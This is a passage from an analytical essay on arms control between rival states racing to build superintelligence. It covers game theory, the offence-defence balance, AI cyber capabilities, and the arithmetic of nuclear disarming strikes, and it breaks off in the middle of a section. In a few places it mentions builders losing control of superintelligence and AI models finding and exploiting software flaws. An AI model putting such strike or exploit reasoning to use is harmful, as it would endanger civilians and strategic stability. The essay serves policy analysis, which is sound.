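# Offence-Defence Balance and Arms Control Before a Decisive Strategic Advantage

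## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Arms control is agreement between rival states to limit weapons or other military capabilities to reduce the risk, damage or cost of war. But a state that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than if it had never signed. How much worse off depends partly on how far ahead the cheater can get, and partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully.

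Suppose the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across all strategically important tasks. Suppose too that both governments would rather live without it than race for it. Each still has to consider what would happen if a project in the other country continued in secret and succeeded. The deal has a fair chance if the country without superintelligence would lose some ground and catch up later. If that country would instead be permanently at the other's mercy, even a fairly small suspicion of cheating could wreck the deal.

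American officials had a version of this argument around 1950, when they debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. They disagreed about how bad it would be if the Soviet Union built one first. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain" (quoted in Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, 1978).

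### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in this position even when neither wants to attack the other. John Herz named this mechanism the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less safe and do the same. In Jervis's shorter version, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

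The British navy before the First World War is one of Jervis's examples. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British tended to overlook this. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans saw the British fleet as a threat because their colonies and merchant ships were exposed to it.

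A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis also reproduces, has the same blind spot. It considered whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a "defensive advantage". If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, they would waste a good deal of money and end up roughly where they started. It concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, the memorandum leaves out the fourth case, in which neither side builds, and that is the only case arms control is about.

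The security dilemma may affect states more severely in some conditions than in others. Jervis distinguished four worlds, according to whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects that approach and argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing. If Rosato is right, arms control has much less scope than Jervis thought, whatever the technology.

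### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A state might break a limit because it is afraid or because it is tempted. Two standard games from game theory separate these motives.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for the others. They all like stag best, so nobody has a reason to leave his post unless he thinks somebody else is about to. Here is the same game with two states, A and B, and a limit on weapons. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's.

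| Stag hunt | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the limit | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A cheats | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this game, under the name "trust dilemma", to a race for superintelligence, and the numbers here come from that paper. (Its printed table seems to swap the two cells where only one state cheats, so the order here follows its description of the game.) If B keeps the limit, A gets 10 by keeping it too and 2 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by cheating. Each state does best by doing whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and an arms race are both stable.

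For the prisoner's dilemma, change one thing: let the state that cheats alone get 15 instead of 2.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the limit | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| A cheats | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by cheating whatever B does, since 15 beats 10 and 1 beats 0. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 10. Reassurance doesn't help here, because a state that is certain its rival will cooperate can get 15 by cheating. If the two sides play the game repeatedly, cooperation can become rational, under conditions that need to be worked out separately.

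In a stag hunt, inspectors may only need to show each side that the other is complying, while in a prisoner's dilemma there also has to be a penalty for violations.

In the stag hunt, let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps the limit. Keeping the limit is then worth 10*p* to A, and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping it is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. Because A needs so little trust in B, Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

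But the result depends heavily on the 0 in the table. If being cheated means losing one's independence, scored at −100, then keeping the limit is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and A should keep it only if *p* is above 101/109, about 93%. This is still a stag hunt, in which both states like mutual restraint best, and neither has become greedier. Yet a one-in-ten doubt about the other is now enough to start the race. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest force driving the security dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if the government holds back. If it regards loss of control and domination by the rival as equally bad, it builds.

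Katzke and Futerman say the rivals are in a stag hunt, because they think the prize for winning is poor. A rival may attack before the project is finished, the builders may lose control of the system, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's government. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care about survival more than expansion. A government that thinks those dangers are small, or that wants dominance for its own sake, would value winning at 15 rather than 2. I don't see how an outsider could tell which game the rivals are in from the technology alone, without knowing what their leaders believe.

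Making a race look worse helps cooperation only up to a point. If leaders come to think that a race would be worse than being cheated, they are playing the game Jervis calls Chicken. A state that expects its rival to race would then hold back, and the rival, knowing this, can threaten to race unless it gets what it wants.

### What arms control is for

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the nuclear strategist Morton Halperin, is the classic statement of arms control. It lists three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to minimise the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Heroes of Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Most analysts since have considered preventing war the most important aim, according to Larsen and Wirtz's *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*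 (2009).

The list does not include having fewer weapons. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, Schelling wrote that it was not clear that arms control would reduce armament. This separates arms control from disarmament, whose supporters regard weapons as the main cause of conflict. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack.

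This seemingly perverse idea follows from how an unwanted war might start, which Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. If striking first gives a large advantage and both sides think war is likely, a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. The other government sees the preparations and gets ready to strike too. Missiles that can survive a first strike remove much of the reason to strike first. Enemies can therefore have common interests in matters of military strength, which was a surprising claim in the 1950s.

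Jervis acknowledges that the theory describes wars that come from mutual fear, as some historians think happened in 1914, and is much less useful against a state that simply wants to conquer. Britain's attempt to conciliate Germany in the 1930s is the usual example. Some cooperation is possible even with such a state, since the two sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas on each other. But fewer mutual limits are worth having when the rival is more aggressive.

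A state that signs a treaty still tries to get its way. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes the tension between stability and coercion in Schelling's own work. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memorandum recommending that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the risk for Soviet leaders, with the destruction of targets incidental. That same year, he was also explaining how to make nuclear war less likely. Gavin argues that the United States pursued stability and coercion together, and anyone assessing a deal today should probably expect the same of both parties.

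### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He was thinking mainly of what an AI system, or the project that built it, might acquire. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. The United States and Russia, for example, can each destroy the other without being able to dominate it.

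In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a definition better suited to states, taken from forthcoming work by Coates. They define a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. The enormous American lead of the late 1940s was not a DSA by this definition, because it was temporary. Only the United States had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and some American officers argued for war while that lasted. But as pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, both governments knew that the Soviet bomb was coming.

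The blogger pimpale, who writes on AI and strategy, would also require that the holder be politically willing to use the advantage. It seems safer to leave willingness out here, because a government deciding whether to sign an agreement has to consider what its rival could do under a later leader as well as what the current one intends.

A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival would be very hard to achieve. Patell and Guest point out that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below what it would consider disastrous. They think it is far from clear that AI, or anything else, will make this possible. That question needs to be judged separately.

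### Before and after

As long as no state has a DSA, a state that discovers cheating can leave the treaty and build up its own forces. As a last resort, it still has its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Jervis explains that when a state can survive being cheated, the sides no longer have to move at the same moment. A state can wait to see what its rival does and then respond, so it need not cheat merely because the rival might. Inspection cannot reveal what anyone will want in ten years' time, but it is useful under these conditions because it warns a state while it can still respond. The sides can also break a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other defects at any one of them.

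Jervis argues that cooperation has the best chance between two states that would not suffer greatly from one act of cheating but would suffer heavily over the years if the whole arrangement collapsed. States can be in that position before one of them has a DSA, but not afterwards.

Patell and Guest explain that states usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings, which give an injured party later chances to respond. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could take those chances away, so its promise not to exploit the advantage would depend on its own goodwill and that of every successor. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that the promiser cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it.

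A state that thinks its rival is close to a DSA may also prefer preventive war, fought now because the rival will be stronger later. Patell and Guest stress that this belief is enough to create the danger, even if a DSA is technically impossible. The period before a DSA is therefore when arms control can work, but it may also be frightening, particularly if nobody can tell how much time is left.

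Most of the historical evidence comes from agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. They signed SALT II in 1979 and START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START entered into force in 2011. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that it expired in February 2026.

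Anyone judging whether a new deal of this kind would hold must first work out whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether each side gains more by keeping the deal than by breaking it. If the answers leave room for an agreement, the remaining practical questions are what to limit, how to check compliance, how to enforce the limit, and when and with whom to negotiate.

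## Assessing whether offence or defence has the advantage

A state that discovers its rival has violated an arms control agreement can restore its safety by spending more on defence, if defence is cheap. If attack is cheap, the state may feel it has to start cheating too, or strike first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than "the" balance, because which side has the advantage depends on what the attacker wants, how it attacks and whom it attacks. Europe in 1914, for example, had at least two balances. As Jervis describes it, the armies rushed to attack because their generals believed that whichever side moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable lead. The admirals did not believe this about their fleets, and the navies prepared to defend,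 because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected the harbours.

### Two ways to measure it

Jervis proposed two tests of whether offence or defence has the advantage. The first, which matters most for arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second, which matters most for crises, is whether a state with today's forces does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow.

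Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare total costs instead. They take the cost of the forces an attacker would need to capture territory and divide it by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this ratio upside down, so in their work a higher number means an easier attack.)

Suppose a defender's forces cost $10 billion, and a rival would need to spend $30 billion to overrun them. The ratio of attack cost to defence cost is 3 to 1, and a rival with $20 billion would fail. If a new weapon cuts the cost of a successful attack to $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1 and the same rival can now win, although neither side has changed its budget. Even at 3 to 1, a rival with $40 billion could win.

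Now suppose the 3 to 1 ratio also holds for every extra dollar. If the rival adds $900 million of attacking forces, the defender can cancel them for $300 million. The rival may find those new forces threatening and add $100 million, and the defender then adds about $33 million. Each increase is smaller than the last, so the race dies out. With the ratio reversed, the defender would need $2.7 billion to cancel the original $900 million, and the rival might then want $8.1 billion. This is why Jervis expected states to avoid most arms races when defence has the advantage, provided they don't demand too much security.

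The two measures can also give different results. If the defender raises its spending from $10 billion to $11 billion and the attacker's costs rise only from $30 billion to $31 billion, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is still 2.8 to 1 in the defender's favour. But the attacker needed only $1 billion to overcome the last $1 billion spent on defence. The ratio of totals is the one to use when judging whether existing forces could be overrun, but negotiators seeking to cap future growth need to know how much more the attacker must spend to overcome each additional dollar of defence.

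The offence-defence balance is hard to measure. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that $20,000 missiles gave defenders an advantage over $500,000 tanks. Closer study of the war cast doubt on that conclusion, and Jervis could not say whether conventional weapons favoured offence or defence.

Glaser and Kaufmann, like Garfinkel and Dafoe, exclude timing from the offence-defence balance and treat it separately, as first-strike advantage. This makes the concept simpler, but anyone judging a treaty still has to consider timing, because a week in which both governments think the first to fire will win is dangerous even if the cost ratio favours defence over ten years.

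### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis's four worlds are defined by the offence-defence balance and by distinguishability, which is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The prospects for cooperation differ in each world.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Arms races are likely and cooperation is extremely hard. | States still alarm one another, but each gains more safety from its own arms than the other loses. Cooperation is quite likely if their security demands are reasonable. |
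| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. Attacks may still succeed, so false suspicions can ruin cooperation. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. Cooperation is easiest here. |

Jervis thought that for most of history defence had the advantage, but offensive and defensive forces were hard to tell apart. Fortifications usually made attack harder, but the armies that supported them could also march across a border. European leaders before 1914 behaved as if offence had the advantage and the two kinds of force could not be told apart. Jervis argues that if they had understood machine guns and trenches, they would have been in a world where defence had the advantage and defensive forces were recognisable as such, and even Germany, with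 enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure with strong defences.

If outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, rivals can ban the offensive ones and keep the rest. Diplomats between the world wars spent much time trying to do this. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it was hopeless, since whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some weapons fell well to one side, even without a precise dividing line. Most of the delegates agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker.

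Jervis's rule is that a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Forts and fixed guns fit this rule, as does Russia's broad railway gauge, which made it hard for anybody to run supply trains across the border. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles also seem to fit the rule. Forts can also free a state to be aggressive elsewhere. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could no longer come to their aid.

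The naval agreements of 1922 avoided some of these difficulties by limiting ships and bases together. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan was then unlikely to beat the American fleet far from Japanese waters, and the United States would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases to attack Japan. Both countries were reasonably secure for a time, even though battleships can be used for either attack or defence.

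### Why nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning

When two nuclear-armed rivals cannot protect their populations, each relies on the threat of retaliation. This makes a shield over a city offensive and a missile aimed at a city defensive, the reverse of ordinary usage. If one side builds a shield that works, or becomes able to destroy the other's missiles on the ground, it can attack, or threaten to, without fearing retaliation. The other side then loses its only protection, even if the shield's builders wanted only safety. A missile that can survive an attack and hit a city, but cannot destroy the other side's missiles, is useful only for retaliation, so both sides can own such missiles without making each other less safe.

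Jervis counts mutual deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence. A state can protect its retaliatory force for much less than its rival must spend to threaten that force. In the 1970s, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1% of its national product.

Different arsenals put the superpowers in different boxes of the table. Land-based missiles can either retaliate or attack the other side's missiles, so outsiders cannot tell what they are for. If each missile carries one warhead and destroying a silo takes two, an attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one. A MIRV is a missile carrying several separately aimed warheads. One with ten warheads could destroy five silos, which would give both sides reason to fire first and put them in the most dangerous box. Jervis thought submarine missiles were safer because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military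 targets and were not suited to hunting other submarines. If nobody could find the submarines, the superpowers would be in the safest box. If anti-submarine warfare became very effective, with or without AI, attack would regain the advantage.

Submarine missiles have since become accurate enough to threaten hardened silos, so the distinction is weaker than it was in 1978. Critics at the time also objected that a state with more warheads could fight a limited nuclear war or win a test of nerve. Jervis answered that this would work only if both governments believed it, and that the United States could weaken the belief by consistently calling it nonsense.

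### Does the theory explain war?

The usual test case is 1914. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), Stephen Van Evera argued that soldiers and politicians across Europe had greatly overestimated the power of attack. This made expansion look easy and necessary, and delay in a crisis look fatal. The generals were wrong to think their weapons favoured attack, but the war still fits offence-defence theory if the theory is about beliefs rather than the actual balance.

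Keir Lieber disputes this reading. *The New History of World War I* (2007) argued that German leaders knew a war might be long and bloody and chose it anyway, in pursuit of dominance in Europe. If so, better information about machine guns would not have stopped them. The 1930s also show that a belief in defence can calm peaceful states without restraining an aggressive one. Jervis recounts how Britain and France expected defence to dominate again and felt they could safely keep a relaxed military posture. Germany looked for ways round the trenches because Hitler wanted to overturn the existing order.

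In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy concluded that the idea of an offence-defence balance was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis. He found that scholars had used the term for the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first. These can give different answers about whether offence or defence has the advantage.

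Lieber and Stephen Biddle doubt that technology determines whether offence or defence has the advantage. One of Lieber's cases in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) is the railway, which helped the defenders in 1914 although people had expected it to help attackers by moving armies faster. The French used their railways to shift troops to the Marne, while the advancing Germans had marched far ahead of their railheads. Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), stresses how armies use their weapons. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines with much the same weapons that had produced years of stalemate. In July 1944, when tanks and aircraft supposedly favoured attack, more than a thousand British tanks failed to break through a deep German defence in Normandy.

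Responding to earlier criticism, Sean Lynn-Jones argued in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995) that the theory only requires judging whether the available technology as a whole makes conquest easier or harder, not classifying each weapon as offensive or defensive. Attackers can use machine guns too, for example, but machine guns still made trenches harder to take. Glaser and Kaufmann accept that the balance depends on geography, nationalism and the size of forces as well as technology. They say analysts can estimate it with the methods military planners already use to assess a campaign, and that critics have exaggerated the difficulty.

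The remaining dispute is largely about how to treat military skill. Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and they treat blunders separately. Biddle sees differences in how well armies fight as much of what needs to be explained. An assessor can use both approaches. Assuming the best use of forces shows what a rival could eventually do with a technology, which matters for a treaty meant to last decades. What the rival's forces can do today matters more for the next crisis.

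In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) tested whether shifts in the offence-defence balance across the international system changed the number of wars and militarised disputes. Their results cast doubt on such an effect. A system-wide average may hide differences between pairs of states, so the balance could still affect two particular rivals, but the results count against treating it as the main explanation for war and peace.

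A larger offensive advantage is not always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need expensive forces to deter each other and the wars that do happen are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. If the model is right, an arms control limit that removes only part of an attacker's advantage could leave both sides worse off. However, even a short war would be very bad for the loser if it never recovered its independence.

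### More spending can change the answer

Lynn-Jones illustrated the balance with an attacker who must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change as both budgets grow, so $6 million might not beat $2 million. For example, half a wall along a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk round it, so a defender who doubles its budget and completes the wall gets far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans came through Belgium.

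Their model of hacking makes the point with numbers. Attackers and defenders both search a piece of software for flaws. If the attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed, the attacker has a "zero day", a weakness that the software's developers and users don't know about. Let *N* be the number of flaws, and let *A* and *D* be the numbers that the attacker and the defender find, neither of which can exceed *N*. If the two search independently, the defender misses any given flaw with probability 1 − *D*/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero days:

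*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Take software with ten flaws, and let both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search software for flaws, more searching by both sides at first helps the attacker, because they rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because it leaves fewer and fewer for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of invasion, where larger armies on both sides at first help the attacker, who can concentrate forces on gaps in the defender's line, and then help the defender once it has enough troops to hold the whole front.

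The pattern requires that a defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, an average of 2 missiles get through in an attack of 10 and 20 get through in an attack of 100, so more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

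The hacking model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real developers write new code all the time. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. They also have to fix the flaws and get users to install the fixes, which can take much longer than finding the flaws. However, if both sides use similar automated tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

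This matters for AI because software is easy to copy. A government that can run one good bug-finding program can run thousands, so AI could move both sides from the top of the table to the bottom quite quickly. A treaty that stopped them near the middle would keep them where attack is most rewarding.

### What the evidence on AI shows so far

Hacking is the best-studied case. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so there was no general answer. Cost ratios are of little help because published estimates of the cost of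 an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of about a million.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, found and exploited zero days in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published that June, reviewed the public evidence. It found a large improvement in exploiting flaws, meaning turning them into working attacks, which put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because reports of new flaws had risen sharply but so had spending on the search for them.

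Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, even if no one has built an attack on it, whereas attackers need a working attack. So a model that improves mostly at exploiting flaws probably helps attackers more, at least against systems whose owners are slow to install repairs.

How well the target is defended also matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. A government would need that ability to disable a rival's armed forces, although criminals can do plenty of damage to hospitals and small firms without it.

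Who gets a model first may matter as much as what it can do. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies so that they could secure their software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if the attacker and defender each find two of ten flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days, meaning flaws that it has found and the defender has not. If better tools let the defender find eight while the attacker still finds two, this falls to 0.4. If the attacker then finds eight as well, it returns to 1.6. The head start is therefore valuable only if defenders use it to get ahead and stay ahead. This one was short, as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of the Mythos model, to the public in June.

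Whether drones favour offence or defence depends on the attacker's objective. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected larger swarms to help attackers at first. They thought it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders would recover if their own drones could fill the airspace around a target, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. In Ukraine by 2025, drone operators on both sides could hit most vehicles that came near the front, which made it very hard to mass forces for a breakthrough and so favoured the defence of territory. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and struck air bases thousands of kilometres from the front, which no invading army could have reached. People piloted most of the drones in this war, so the war is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI.

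In biology, attackers may have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders may need months to make and distribute a vaccine. AI has already affected one defence, the screening of DNA orders. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins and tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use would recognise them. It missed many. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Defenders fixed much of the problem, but only because researchers had looked for it before an attacker exploited it, and missing 3% may still be too many if an attacker needs only one success. States have a further reason for caution, because a contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it.

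A useful assessment of the offence-defence balance would name a particular attack and target, define success, and state the level of spending and the years it covers. The general claim that "AI favours offence" does not tell a negotiator what to restrict. A ban on models that find software flaws, for example, could leave defenders worse off, because they use the same models to repair their systems. A more specific assessment might conclude that AI helps criminals attack hospitals this year, helps software companies defend their products in three years' time, and makes little difference to an army trying to cross a defended border. For an agreement between nuclear-armed rivals, most of these findings matter less than whether any attack or combination of attacks could leave one side unable to resist or retaliate.

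## Judging whether a decisive advantage is within reach

As long as a rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, there is a limit to what anyone can force it to do. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are much stronger, but the United States still has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders would risk nuclear war for. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, gave this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had written *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) about whether AI would remove that limit. They think it probably won't, though they are much less sure about a world in which AI improves very suddenly.

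To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, stop the rival from firing them, or shoot them down in flight. It would probably have to combine all three, because none is likely to work completely.

### What a disarming strike requires

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Missile submarines are the hardest targets. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and background noise drowns out most of the sound a modern submarine makes. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. An attacker also has to find all of them at about the same time, since one surviving submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

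AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that human analysts would miss. In response, the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

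Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of the trucks sit in garrisons whose locations are known, but in a crisis their crews would drive them out and hide them. AI can search satellite images much faster than people, which can narrow down the area an attacker has to hit. But tunnels, dummy trucks and netting over roads can undo some of that narrowing, and a country doesn't need advanced AI to build them.

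Silos cannot move, so their owners may plan to launch on warning, firing while the attacking missiles are still in the air. To destroy the missiles in their silos, an attacker has to hit them before the launch order goes out. pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says that leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess a warning and order a response, and that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten. Launch on warning is dangerous because warnings can be false. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts how a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false and reported a malfunction.

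The attacker could also try to cut leaders off from their forces. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help the attacker do this, and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send a launch order if its leaders were dead.

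Any missiles that survive all this have to be shot down. The United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate that an American shield (the current plan is called Golden Dome) would cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years, and it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed torpedo, which a missile shield would not stop.

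### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a rival has 400 weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, regardless of whether it destroys the others. On average, 20 weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^400, or about one in 800 million.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
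| 95% | 20 | 1 in 800 million |
| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.83% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

To have an even chance of destroying every weapon, an attacker must therefore succeed against each one about 99.8% of the time. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% still leaves the attacker with a 98% chance of facing retaliation.

A missile defence makes up for some of this. If it stops 80% of the 20 surviving weapons, 4 get through. Current American interceptors could in theory come close to that. If each has a 55% chance of hitting, two fired at the same missile will both miss about 20% of the time, and 44 interceptors are enough to fire two at each of 20 missiles. In a real attack, some of those missiles would carry several warheads or decoys, and more than 4 weapons would probably get through. After a strike that destroys 95% of the weapons, the defence would have to stop about 96.5%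 of the survivors to have an even chance of letting none through.

This calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but weapons in real arsenals share weaknesses. The submarines in one class may all make the same noise, and the silos may all receive launch orders through the same network. In the extreme case, the attacker's whole plan relies on one such flaw. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the flaw is real and the attacker destroys all 400 weapons, and a 5% chance that it isn't and all 400 survive. The average number of survivors is still 20, but the chance of destroying every weapon rises from one in 800 million to 95%.

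Putting many weapons in one place is a milder version of the same thing. If 100 weapons are on five submarines, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each submarine, it sinks all five about 77% of the time. If the 100 weapons were hidden separately, and the attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all less than 1% of the time.

So an assessor learns more from examining what the warheads depend on than from counting them. The United States keeps its weapons on submarines, in silos and on bombers because one discovery is unlikely to defeat all three. The attacker's interceptors share weaknesses too. A decoy that fools one will probably fool the second one fired at the same target, so two interceptors may be hardly better than one. In the extreme case above, an attacker who is wrong about the flaw faces 400 weapons instead of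 20.

### Where the two sides disagree

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He argued that a lead of a year or so in superintelligence could be militarily decisive even against a nuclear power, partly because better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers.

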